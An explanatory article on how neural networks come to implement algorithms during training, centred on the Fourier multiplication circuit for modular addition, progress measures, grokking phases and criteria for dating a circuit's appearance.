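# When and how a neural network comes to implement the algorithm later found in its weights

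## What does it mean to find an algorithm in a network and ask when it arose?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out, from the numbers inside a neural network, which computation the network carries out. In a few cases, researchers have been able to write that computation down as an algorithm. For example, one small network uses trigonometric identities to add two numbers and find the remainder after division by 113. No programmer wrote this algorithm into the network. It arose at some point during training, which started from random numbers and adjusted them until the network's answers were correct. Most studies examine a network at a single moment, usually the end of training. They describe the algorithm but leave open when it arose, how its parts came together, and whether the finished network holds any evidence of either.

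### Networks, training and checkpoints

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its activations are the intermediate results it computes between input and output, and they change with the input while the weights stay the same. A loss function compares the output with the right answer and gives a single number that is larger when the output is worse.

Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. At each step a program calculates, for every weight, which direction of change would reduce the loss on a batch of examples, and then moves all the weights slightly in that direction. Many training runs add weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. In its simplest form the update is

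$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(\nabla L(w) + \lambda w)$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\eta$ the step size and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay. The decay term keeps acting after the loss on the training examples has almost vanished, so a network can go on changing inside when its answers to those examples no longer do.

Researchers usually split their examples into a training set, which they use to update the network's weights, and a test set, which they hold back. A memorizing solution works only on the training set, as a lookup table would, while a generalizing solution also works on unseen examples. Researchers cannot tell the two apart from performance on the training set alone.

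A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training. Each checkpoint is a complete working network, so researchers can run any analysis on it that they can run on the finished network. Naomi Saphra, who studies the training of language models, said in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025) that companies seldom share intermediate checkpoints, and that access to more than one training run of a large model is rarer still.

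Researchers in this field often encounter *grokking*, in which a network generalizes long after it has fitted its training data. Training accuracy becomes nearly perfect early, while test accuracy stays poor for a long time and then climbs sharply. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that grokking occurs almost exclusively in closed tasks such as modular arithmetic.

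A *phase change* is a short stretch of training in which the loss or some ability changes abruptly. The term describes the measured change, and the individual parts of the network may have been changing gradually throughout.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of these networks are transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its embedding is a table that converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total at each position. Every later component reads from the residual stream and adds to it.

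Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers both add to the stream. An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it compares a query vector with the key vectors of the positions available to it, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted average of those positions' value vectors to the stream. An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector there by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for each possible next token, and a standard formula turns these scores into probabilities.

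Since every component adds its output, the stream after $\ell$ layers is a plain sum, if one leaves out the rescaling steps between layers:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the embedding, and $\text{Attn}_k$ and $\text{MLP}_k$ are what the attention heads and the MLP of layer $k$ add. This additive structure makes transformers comparatively easy to analyze, because a researcher can delete or replace one term and run the rest of the network as before.

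### What it takes to claim that a network runs an algorithm

A circuit is a set of weights and components in a network that together carry out one computation. A researcher who claims that a network contains a circuit has to state the computation, match components to its steps, and show by experiment that the network depends on each component for the step matched to it. For example, an induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. A researcher who claims that a network relies on induction heads should be able to identify them and show that removing them makes the network worse at continuing repeated sequences.

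The experimental part is what separates such a claim from a description of patterns. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found four different uses of the word "mechanistic" among researchers, and the narrowest technical one requires a claim about causes. The usual test is ablation, which means removing or overwriting part of the computation to see what depends on it. If $M$ is some score of performance, the effect of a set of components $S$ is

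$$M(\text{normal run}) - M(\text{run with } S \text{ overwritten})$$

The result depends heavily on what replaces the original activations. Setting them to zero is simple, but it can put later layers in a state they never encounter in normal use, and that state may itself cause the damage. To avoid this, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) replaced each head's output with its average over their set of tasks in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* Other researchers copy in activations from a run on an altered input.

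Ablating a circuit shows whether the behaviour depends on it. The converse experiment keeps the circuit intact and overwrites everything outside it, to test whether the circuit is sufficient. Few small circuits pass both tests cleanly. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of behavioural variance, and they attribute part of the difficulty to redundant pathways. When pathways are redundant, removing a component that contributes to the behaviour can have little effect, because other components compensate.

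An ablation can also overstate a component's role. Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 language models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters on tasks conveyed by ten worked examples in the prompt. Removing induction heads reduced accuracy, which seemed to confirm that the models rely on these heads for the tasks. But some induction heads also scored high as "function vector" heads, which carry a compact encoding of the task. When Yin and Steinhardt spared the top 2% of function vector heads, removing induction heads from models above one billion parameters did about as much harm as removing heads at random. Most of the original loss in accuracy had come from heads with both properties.

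An easy safeguard is to apply the same analysis to the network before training. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which two popular tools, sparse autoencoders and saliency maps, gave plausible interpretations of networks with random weights. Sparse autoencoders split activations into separately interpretable features, and saliency maps mark the parts of an input that most affect the output. Because these networks were untrained, the interpretations could not reflect anything learned in training.

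### Why the finished network does not give its own history

An analysis that passes all of these tests still describes only one set of weights. Two training runs could in principle reach identical weights by different routes, and no input or ablation would then distinguish the two networks. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, compares the analysis of a finished network to anatomy and the study of its training to embryology. The comparison holds in this respect, since a single dissection of an adult does not reveal the order in which the organs grew.

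Components can change roles during training. Yin and Steinhardt tracked heads through training and found that many function vector heads began as induction heads, then gradually lost the induction pattern as they took on their later role. They saw no head change in the opposite direction. Someone who examined such a head only at the end of training would describe its current function correctly but have no reason to suspect the earlier one.

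A component can also lose its role without taking on another. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports on small transformers whose induction heads are in the second layer. At the end of training, cutting the direct route from the first-layer heads to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98%. The same cut at earlier checkpoints showed that these heads had once helped reduce the loss through that route.

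### Saphra's argument for studying training

Saphra's 2023 essay in The Gradient, *Interpretability Creationism*, makes the general case for studying how a network develops. The title is her name for methods that look only at a network's final state and ignore how it got there. She draws on evolutionary biology to describe several ways a visible structure can mislead. Like the human tailbone, it may be vestigial, having served a function only earlier in training. It may depend on another structure that had to come first, as complex eyes depended on simple light sensing. Structures may compete, so that the growth of one weakens another. Some may also be side effects that never had a function.

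Her best-known example concerns image classifiers, in which some neurons respond strongly to a single class of pictures, such as cats. As she told Quanta Magazine, performance improved when researchers intervened during training to stop such neurons from developing, even though the neurons look essential to the task. Biderman and colleagues, Saphra among them, describe the neurons as a vestige of early training. Ablating them in the finished network could not have settled whether the network needed them, because the relevant comparison is with a network trained without them.

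In another case, from her own work, she and her coauthors repeatedly trained text classifiers from different random starting points and found that the resulting networks fell into clusters that generalized differently. They suspected that training runs became trapped in separate basins, which are regions of low loss separated by regions of higher loss. But the final networks fit equally well with another explanation, that one cluster consisted of slow runs that would eventually have joined the other. Checkpoints helped to decide between the two explanations by showing that networks near the centre of either cluster became more strongly connected to it as training went on, though some other networks crossed over to the better cluster.

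Saphra thinks such checks are still needed when a network has been ablated at the end of training. A neuron may interact so strongly with the rest of the network that switching it off ruins the model's French, even if the neuron has little to do with French. Timing provides separate evidence, since a structure responsible for a function should arise together with it. She proposes that researchers who analyse a trained network repeat the analysis on several intermediate checkpoints and see whether the explanation still makes sense.

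She also concedes that causal claims require interventions, not just observation of a training run, and that some claims need no history. People knew that hearts pump blood long before they knew about evolution. Taken literally, her slogan in the Quanta interview, "Nothing makes sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent," is too strong, because the weights alone determine what a network computes. (Stochastic gradient descent is gradient descent on randomly drawn batches.) History helps when the evidence from the end state fits several explanations, as with the clusters, and it is indispensable for explaining why training produced this structure or predicting what another run would produce. Biderman and colleagues focus mainly on these questions about how training shapes a network. They want a science that lets researchers predict a network's properties before training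 ends, correct a run that is going wrong, and eventually design training to yield chosen properties.

### The developmental interpretability programme

A few months after Saphra's essay, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) announced a research programme in *Towards Developmental Interpretability*. Like Saphra, they want to understand the finished network through the steps that built it. They credit her in a footnote and say that the basic idea is not new.

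Hoogland and colleagues differ from Saphra over what the steps are. Her proposal is neutral about how change happens. They organize theirs around phase transitions as defined in singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe founded. The theory concerns a probability distribution over all possible weight settings, given the data seen so far. As data accumulate, the bulk of this distribution can jump from one kind of setting to a qualitatively different one that better balances accuracy and complexity. If most of a network's structure arises in such jumps, a list of them would record how the network was built, and researchers could interpret the network one transition at a time.

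An ordinary training run, however, is a single path through the space of weights, so it has no distribution that could jump. The founding post acknowledges this and conjectures that most of the phase changes observed in training are transitions in the theory's sense, because the shape of the loss over the space of weights governs both. In 2023 the support for this came from one small model in which the programme's members had checked the details by hand. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who reviewed the post favourably, called the missing link between the idealized statistics and actual gradient descent one of two main gaps in the theory. She also doubted that phase transitions should be central. Hoogland and colleagues listed ways the plan could fail. For example, most structure might form gradually, or transitions might be so frequent that listing them simplifies nothing.

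Views also differ on how much of the training history one has to examine. Daniel Murfet, a coauthor of the post, guessed in the discussion below it that the information needed to understand a structure is present at the transition, so nobody has to "rewind" training and follow the structure step by step. If he is right, a few well-chosen checkpoints would be enough. The programme has also developed a tool for finding these transitions, the local learning coefficient, which estimates a network's effective complexity.

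### Three questions about a circuit's past

The date we give for a circuit's appearance depends on the criterion we use. Some parts may form before the whole circuit works, and the circuit may work weakly for a long time before the network's answers improve. A researcher who tracks only accuracy will tend to date the circuit too late.

To explain how a circuit forms, researchers need to know which parts come first, whether they develop gradually or together, and what in the data or the training procedure drives them. Checkpoints can show the order, but to find the causes researchers have to intervene in training and compare the results.

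The answers to the other two questions depend partly on what evidence justifies inferring a network's history from its end state. Teaching material from Bau Lab, an academic interpretability group, suggests that a circuit that forms just as a capability emerges is likely to be necessary for it. This timing is a good reason to investigate, but some third change at the same moment could have produced both the circuit and the capability.

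Working backward from the final circuit can miss heads that performed the same function earlier in training and then lost it. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) examines three language models of about one billion parameters each. Most of the heads that perform induction at the end of training had already appeared within roughly the first 1%, which on its own suggests an early and stable circuit. But when the researchers screened every head at each checkpoint, they found others that had carried the induction pattern, some of them strongly, and later lost it.

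## How can an analysis of the finished network be turned into a measurement of earlier checkpoints?

Researchers who know which parts of a finished network's computation carry its algorithm can test every earlier checkpoint for those parts. The founding example is *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which studied a small transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. The researchers reverse-engineered the finished network, confirmed the result with ablations, and then ran the same kind of ablation on checkpoints from throughout training. They used the losses after ablation as *progress measures*, quantities that can be computed at every checkpoint and that track the growth of a mechanism before the network's behaviour changes.

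The network has a single layer, with four attention heads and an MLP of 512 neurons. Its input is three tokens (the numbers $a$ and $b$ and an equals sign), and its logits at the equals sign score the 113 possible answers. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. Every update used the full training set, so an epoch (one pass through that set) was a single step. They ran 40,000 epochs of AdamW, a form of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight and applies weight decay separately from the loss gradient. With a decay strength of 1 and a step size of 0.001, weight decay shrinks every weight by 0.1% at each update. A weight that the loss gradient did not maintain would halve in about 700 epochs.

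The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right answer. Spreading the probability evenly over all 113 answers gives a loss of about 4.7, so a higher loss is worse than guessing. The network grokked, meaning that its training accuracy soon reached 100% but its test accuracy came close to that only after about 10,000 epochs.

### The algorithm

Addition modulo 113 can be represented as rotation around a circle. If the numbers 0 to 112 are spaced evenly around a dial, adding $b$ moves the hand $b$ places, and full turns don't change where it ends up. Each unit can also move the hand $k$ places instead of one, where $k$ is called the frequency. The number $a$ then sits at the angle $w_k a$, with $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. Frequencies $k$ and $113-k$ give the same rotation in opposite directions, which leaves 56 distinct frequencies.

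Nanda and colleagues call the algorithm Fourier multiplication. It begins in the embedding, which converts $a$ and $b$ into $\cos(w_k a)$, $\sin(w_k a)$, $\cos(w_k b)$ and $\sin(w_k b)$ for a few frequencies. This step is easy because the embedding table can store any values for each number.

The attention heads and the MLP then combine the two angles into one. If $\theta$ stands for $w_k a$ and $\varphi$ for $w_k b$, the combined angle $w_k(a+b)$ is $\theta+\varphi$, and the angle-addition identities from trigonometry give its cosine and sine:

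$$\cos(\theta+\varphi) = \cos\theta\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\sin\varphi$$

$$\sin(\theta+\varphi) = \cos\theta\sin\varphi + \sin\theta\cos\varphi$$

This is the hard step because the right-hand sides contain products of a term in $a$ and a term in $b$, which multiplying by a fixed matrix cannot produce. An attention head can produce them because it multiplies attention weights by values, and both may vary as waves. The MLP can too, using its nonlinear function, ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. When the input to ReLU is a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$, the output includes a product of the two.

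For each candidate answer $c$, the network then turns the dial back by $c$:

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c)$$

For a given candidate, $\cos(w_k c)$ and $\sin(w_k c)$ are constants, so the last matrices of the network can store them. Those matrices also add up the results for the different frequencies, which gives the logit

$$\text{logit}_c(a,b) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

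where $\alpha_k$ is the strength of frequency $k$. Every cosine in this sum reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct remainder, since the angle is then a whole number of turns. At a wrong answer the cosines differ from one another and partly cancel.

### A worked example with seven numbers

The same calculation can be done by hand with modulus 7. Let $a=3$ and $b=5$, whose sum, 8, leaves remainder 1. At frequency 1, each step is one seventh of a turn, about 51.4 degrees, so 3 is at 154.3 degrees and 5 is at 257.1. Their cosines are −0.90 and −0.22, and their sines are 0.43 and −0.97. The first identity gives $(-0.90)(-0.22) - (0.43)(-0.97) \approx 0.62$, and the second gives 0.78. These are the cosine and sine of 51.4 degrees, the position of 1 on the dial.

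Turning back by each candidate $c$ gives the scores below, with both strengths $\alpha_k$ set to 1.

| Candidate $c$ | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **1 (correct)** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer already has the highest logit, but it leads the next candidates, 0 and 2, by only 0.38. Adding frequency 2, which gives those two candidates low logits, widens the lead to 1.60. The right answer's probability is 31% with frequency 1 alone and 59% with both. A network can push this probability close to 100% by scaling up all the logits, which requires larger weights.

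With 113 numbers, the correct answer's lead from a single frequency of strength 1 shrinks to about 0.0015, so the network needs several frequencies much more. Nanda and colleagues illustrate this with frequencies that their network uses. Frequency 14 gives a score of 0.998 to an answer that is wrong by 8, but frequency 35 gives the same answer −0.990. An answer that is wrong by 16 scores high on both, at 0.994 and 0.961, so the network needs a third frequency, 52, to lower that answer's total score.

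### Evidence from the finished network

The first sign of this algorithm in the network was that almost everything in it repeated at regular intervals as $a$ and $b$ varied. A Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves, showed that the embedding had sizeable components at only six of the 56 frequencies. Later layers made significant use of five of them, which Nanda and colleagues call the *key frequencies*: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. It is unclear from the finished weights whether the sixth ever served a function.

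The map from MLP neurons to logits was equally sparse. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, reproduced this 113 × 512 matrix with an error under 0.55% of its size. The neurons' combined activity along each direction followed $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ or $\sin(w_k(a+b))$, with 93% to 98% of the variance explained. This is fairly direct evidence for the second step of the algorithm, because the identities should yield these quantities.

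Most individual neurons also fitted the description. For 433 of the 512, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained over 85% of the variance. Two of the four attention heads multiplied waves at one frequency each, while the other two carried all five frequencies and only made the embedding's output larger. Nanda and colleagues speculate that weight decay keeps the embedding small and that the network uses these two heads to compensate.

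The formula with five cosines and five fitted strengths explained 95% of the variance in the logits over all combinations of $a$, $b$ and $c$. To find out whether the remaining 5% contributes to the answers, Nanda and colleagues ablated parts of the computation, replacing or removing them, and measured the loss each time.

| Change to the finished network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | $2.4\times10^{-7}$ |
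| Replace 433 neurons with their one-frequency formulas | $2.5\times10^{-7}$ |
| Keep only the $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$ parts of the neurons | $5.5\times10^{-8}$ |
| Keep only the ten key directions between MLP and logits | $1.2\times10^{-7}$ |
| Remove those ten directions and keep all others | 5.27 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | $7.2\times10^{-8}$ |

Removing the ten directions makes the network perform worse than guessing. Removing everything else from the logits slightly improves performance, so the unexplained part was doing a little harm. The improvement is tiny in absolute terms because the intact network already assigns the right answer a probability of more than 99.9999%. Both tests give clear results, which is rare for a circuit, and together they show that the key frequencies are necessary and sufficient.

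Four more networks, trained from other random starting points, gave the same result with different frequencies. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. Removing the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and removing all the other frequencies lowered it.

### From ablation to progress measures

The last row of the table describes an operation on the logits alone. Nothing in it requires the network to be finished, and a researcher can carry it out on any checkpoint. For each candidate $c$, the logit is a function of the two inputs, and a two-dimensional Fourier transform splits it into waves in $a$ and $b$. Nanda and colleagues sort these into three parts:

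$$z = z_{\text{constant}} + z_{\text{key}} + z_{\text{rest}}$$

Here $z_{\text{key}}$ contains the waves $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$ at the five key frequencies, and $z_{\text{rest}}$ contains all the others. Two losses follow from the split:

$$\text{restricted loss} = L(z_{\text{constant}} + z_{\text{key}})$$

$$\text{excluded loss} = L_{\text{train}}(z_{\text{constant}} + z_{\text{rest}})$$

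Restricted loss is low if the key frequencies alone are enough to solve the task. It measures how good the generalizing solution has become, even while other activity in the network has a larger effect on the output.

Excluded loss is high if the network depends on the key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues compute it only on the training examples, where a memorizing solution also gives right answers, to find out which solution is producing them. This relies on the assumption that memorization does not depend on any particular frequencies. A lookup table should spread over all 12,769 waves, so deleting a few dozen should barely damage it, whereas the same deletion destroys Fourier multiplication.

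Both measures use frequencies chosen from the finished network. A checkpoint that solved the task with other frequencies would have a high restricted loss, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that it contained no such algorithm. Nanda and colleagues tried a variant that partly avoids this problem. It calculates the excluded loss separately for each of the 56 frequencies and takes the largest value, so it needs no list of key frequencies. They report that the resulting curves look broadly similar. The variant still assumes that the algorithm works with frequencies.

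### Three phases in one training run

The two measures change at times during training when the ordinary loss curves are flat. Nanda and colleagues divide the run into three phases, whose boundaries coincide with bends in the curve for the total size of the weights.

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | falls | high | falls | high |
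| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | flat | rises | starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | stays low | drops suddenly | levels off | keeps falling |

During memorization, the training loss and the excluded loss fall together. The network fits its training examples just as well without the key frequencies, so it must be fitting them by other means. The key frequencies alone produce useless answers, so restricted loss is high. These early checkpoints also serve as a control, because restricted loss would be low from the start if the Fourier analysis found its algorithm in any network.

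Over the next 8,000 epochs, training and test loss stay flat while excluded loss climbs steadily. The network's answers to the training examples are as good as before, but they depend increasingly on the key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues conclude that the network passes smoothly from the memorizing solution to Fourier multiplication, and that weight decay probably drives the change, because the sum of the squared weights falls while training loss stays low.

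In the third phase, test loss and the sum of squared weights both fall sharply. The embedding and the map from neurons to logits quickly become sparser in the Fourier basis. Nanda and colleagues measure this sparsity with the Gini coefficient, which is near zero when all frequencies are about equally strong and near one when a few account for almost all of the strength. The coefficient rises sharply, which is consistent with weight decay removing whatever is not part of the Fourier circuit.

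In these curves, excluded loss rises over thousands of epochs before the network generalizes, which is hard to reconcile with one earlier explanation of grokking. Beren Millidge had suggested that, once a network fits its training data, gradient descent moves at random among the many weight settings that fit equally well until it reaches one that generalizes. If so, there should be no steady progress before it reaches that setting.

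### Why test loss falls last

An intermediate checkpoint contains both the memorizing solution and the Fourier solution, and its logits are the sum of their contributions. Both contributions favour the right answer on training examples, but only the Fourier part does so on unseen pairs, where the memorizing part adds logits unrelated to the right answer.

In the example with seven numbers, suppose the network has never seen the pair 3 and 5, and its Fourier part gives 2.00 to the correct answer and 0.40 to candidate 0, as in the table. If the remains of memorization add 3.00 to candidate 0, that candidate scores 3.40 and the network answers wrongly, although the correct algorithm is present and working. If weight decay then reduces that contribution to 1.50, candidate 0 drops to 1.90 and the network answers correctly. The contribution may have shrunk at an even pace, but the answer changes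 only when the contribution falls below 1.60, the correct answer's lead over candidate 0 in the Fourier part.

Restricted loss is measured after researchers remove the unwanted contribution, so it can fall before test loss does. Nanda and colleagues ran the same comparison with accuracy instead of loss and found that intermediate checkpoints limited to the key frequencies generalized before the intact network did.

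The memorizing weights last as long as they do because the training gradient maintains them against weight decay. This type of loss never reaches exactly zero, so the gradient still reinforces anything that makes the right answers on the training set a little more probable. Once the Fourier circuit provides those answers, the memorizing weights contribute very little, and weight decay shrinks them. Nanda and colleagues add that the circuit reaches the same loss with less total weight than memorization needs, so weight decay acts against the memorizing solution in particular. They present this as an interpretation. The weight curves are consistent with it, but testing the causal claim requires retraining with different weight decay.

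This account is in some tension with the paper's statement that the circuit forms well before grokking. Restricted loss only begins to fall during circuit formation, its curve bends when grokking starts, and it keeps falling through cleanup. The circuit was evidently still getting stronger while the memorizing solution shrank, and both changes would have lowered the test loss. The three phases usefully describe which change dominates at a given time, but one process doesn't necessarily end where the next phase begins.

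### Training without regularization

Nanda and colleagues retrained the network with different amounts of weight decay. Without weight decay, the network fitted its training set but did not generalize during the run. Excluded loss did not rise either, which they take as a sign that the network never formed the circuit. Other researchers have since extracted the algorithm from networks that still memorize, which complicates this kind of inference. Grokking came later with weaker decay and sooner with stronger decay.

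Weight decay is one kind of regularization, which means changing training to hold back complicated solutions. These networks do not grok without regularization, but it does not have to be weight decay. Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each step, and saw grokking in all three runs with a dropout probability of 0.2 and all three with 0.5. A penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values did not produce grokking at any of the three strengths they tried. They suspect that this penalty concentrates the computation in a few neurons, while Fourier multiplication has to spread over many. They also cite work by Thilak and colleagues in which grokking occurred without any explicit regularizer, alongside sudden spikes in the loss, and they guess that the spikes play a similar role to weight decay.

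The amount of data had just as strong an effect. Networks that trained on 10% or 20% of all pairs did not generalize within 40,000 epochs. Those that trained on 30% to 50% grokked, and from 60% upward training and test loss fell together. With a modulus of 53, which leaves far fewer pairs to memorize, a decay strength of 1 was too weak for any network to generalize, but a strength of 5 was enough. With a modulus of 401 and again 30% of the pairs, the network generalized at once. These results fit the view that memorizing takes more total weight with every additional example, while the general algorithm needs about the same amount regardless of the number of examples.

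### What the measures cannot do

The authors name three limitations. The measures apply only to small networks on one particular task. Finding the algorithm behind them took a lot of manual work. And although the measures improve before test loss falls, they cannot be used to predict when it will fall, because no theory specifies how low restricted loss or how high excluded loss must get first.

This third limitation is serious because circuit formation and cleanup happened at different times in runs from different random starting points, even though the architecture, task and settings were the same. All five networks finished memorizing first, by about epoch 1,400, and then went through circuit formation and cleanup in the same order. An analysis of one run therefore supports a claim about the order of events, but the epochs in the table apply only to that run.

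The measures are also less precise under some training conditions. Networks trained with dropout did not have sparse embeddings, and at the lower dropout rate the cosine formula explained only 71% to 74% of the variance in the logits. It explained 64% in a network trained on 80% of all pairs, although that network solved the task almost perfectly. When the formula fits this loosely, splitting the logits into a key part and a remainder is less likely to separate the two solutions.

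### Other tasks and architectures

Nanda and colleagues extended the analysis to two-layer transformers, where excluded loss again rose fairly smoothly before grokking. They also trained small transformers on five-digit addition, on continuing repeated sequences, and on picking out one unusual token from a list. All three tasks produced grokking when training used limited data and weight decay, but the only evidence for these tasks is loss curves.

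*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) applied the whole procedure to a wider family of tasks based on groups. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third, subject to a few conditions. Addition modulo 113 is one example. Another is $S_5$, the set of 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other, and the order matters.

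Angles are no longer enough for such a group, but matrices are. A representation $\rho$ assigns a matrix to each element in such a way that multiplying matrices matches combining elements, so that $\rho(a)\rho(b)=\rho(ab)$. The generalized algorithm looks up the matrices for $a$ and $b$, multiplies them, and scores each candidate $c$ by

$$\text{tr}\left(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\right)$$

where $c^{-1}$ is the element that undoes $c$ and the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The score is highest when $c$ equals the combination of $a$ and $b$, because the product is then the identity matrix. For modular addition the matrices are rotations and the trace works out as $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is the earlier formula again. What had looked like a trick from trigonometry is thus a special case, with representations in place of frequencies.

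Chughtai and colleagues analysed an MLP trained on $S_5$ and found that it relied on two representations. They defined restricted and excluded loss in terms of those two representations and found the same three phases. The phases partly overlapped, and grokking occurred in the cleanup phase.

Chughtai and colleagues also found that the network learned the two representations at very different times, one around epoch 250 and the other around epoch 50,000. The early one, called the sign representation, records only whether a rearrangement amounts to an even or odd number of swaps, which rules out half of the 120 candidates but cannot identify the answer. Removing it from the finished network's logits raised the loss to just 0.0006, whereas removing the later one raised it to 7.23. Tracking each representation separately reveals two episodes of learning, while a combined measure gives one history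 for the whole algorithm. In another run, they observed two distinct drops in test loss, which they attribute to the network learning different representations at different times.

Chughtai and colleagues then examined the finished networks for seven groups, using both MLPs and transformers with four random starting points each. Excluded loss was always above the level of guessing, so all of these networks depended on the representations the analysis had identified. Restricted loss was less uniform. For $S_5$ it was lower than the ordinary test loss, in agreement with the earlier work. For transformers trained on addition modulo 118 it averaged 0.255, against a test loss of $1.7\times10^{-7}$, which means that restricting those networks to the supposed algorithm removed something they needed. Chughtai and colleagues interpret their table as showing that the restriction does not affect performance,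 but this overstates the result for the groups based on modular addition.

Some modular operations, unlike addition, have no algorithm that researchers can write down. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) proposes measures that describe the weights without reference to a complete algorithm. Fourier frequency density is low when a few frequencies dominate a weight matrix, and the Fourier coefficient ratio measures how strongly the matrix leans towards either sines or cosines. One or both measures fall during grokking, but which is informative depends on the operation. Density works well for addition and the coefficient ratio for multiplication. Neither measure involves an ablation, so they show that the weights are taking on a certain form but not how much the network's answers depend on it.

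*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) derives the learned solution and its training dynamics together for two-layer networks. It also divides grokking into three stages and attributes the last to weight decay, which it describes as removing unneeded frequencies from a Fourier representation that is already present in a disturbed form.

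## At what point can the algorithm be said to have appeared?

Researchers date the appearance of an algorithm by at least four criteria. *Behaviour* requires the network to answer correctly on inputs it did not train on. *Contribution* requires the circuit to account for a substantial share of the network's output. *Sufficiency* requires the circuit to give right answers once researchers have removed everything else. *Presence*, the weakest criterion, requires only that the weights contain the algorithm's parameters, such as the frequencies and phases of its waves, whether or not the network uses them. For modular addition, the dates given by these criteria can be thousands of training steps apart.

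### Correct answers on unseen inputs

Behaviour, apparently the simplest criterion, does not give a single date either. In *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*, Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026) re-examined the network that Nanda and colleagues had reverse-engineered, using 500 public checkpoints saved 100 epochs apart. They place the onset of generalization at epoch 2,390, when the test loss had completed 5% of its fall from its peak, and the end at epoch 9,830, when it had completed 95%. Yet at epoch 9,400 the network answered only 51% of unseen pairs correctly. The loss can fall a little without any new right answers, because it also falls when a network becomes less confident in its wrong ones.

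Accuracy has a built-in threshold because a model's answer changes only when a different candidate gets the highest logit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a continuous score $z$ improves gradually but the reported ability appears all at once because the benchmark reports only whether $z$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Counting an answer as correct only if every token is right has a similar effect. If a model gets each token of a ten-token answer right independently with probability $q$, the whole answer is right with probability $q^{10}$, which is 0.1% when $q$ is 0.5, 35% when $q$ is 0.9 and 90% when $q$ is 0.99.

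This argument became prominent in a debate about model size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that such jumps might be a "mirage" produced by the choice of metric. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, they found sharp jumps in all-or-nothing scores such as exact match, while the probabilities the models assigned to individual tokens improved smoothly.

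A late jump in accuracy, known as grokking, is poor evidence that a new algorithm formed at that moment. In *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023) worked out the full course of training for linear networks on linear tasks and found that these networks grok too. They conclude that the sharp rise can be an artefact of how accuracy is defined and need not mark a change from memorization to understanding. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) also reports grokking in linear models and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting curves.

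Some jumps in performance remain when the metric is continuous. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested intermediate checkpoints of language models on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval, using accuracy and two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score (the sum of squared errors in the predicted probabilities). All three began to improve once the pre-training loss fell below a certain level. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), adds that discontinuities can also persist as a split between training runs, where results from different random starting points fall into two groups.

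These replies show that the choice of metric does not explain every jump. They do not establish whether the mechanism first appears at the jump, because even a continuous metric can stay flat while a mechanism grows, as the test loss did for thousands of epochs in Nanda and colleagues' network.

### Hidden progress on parities

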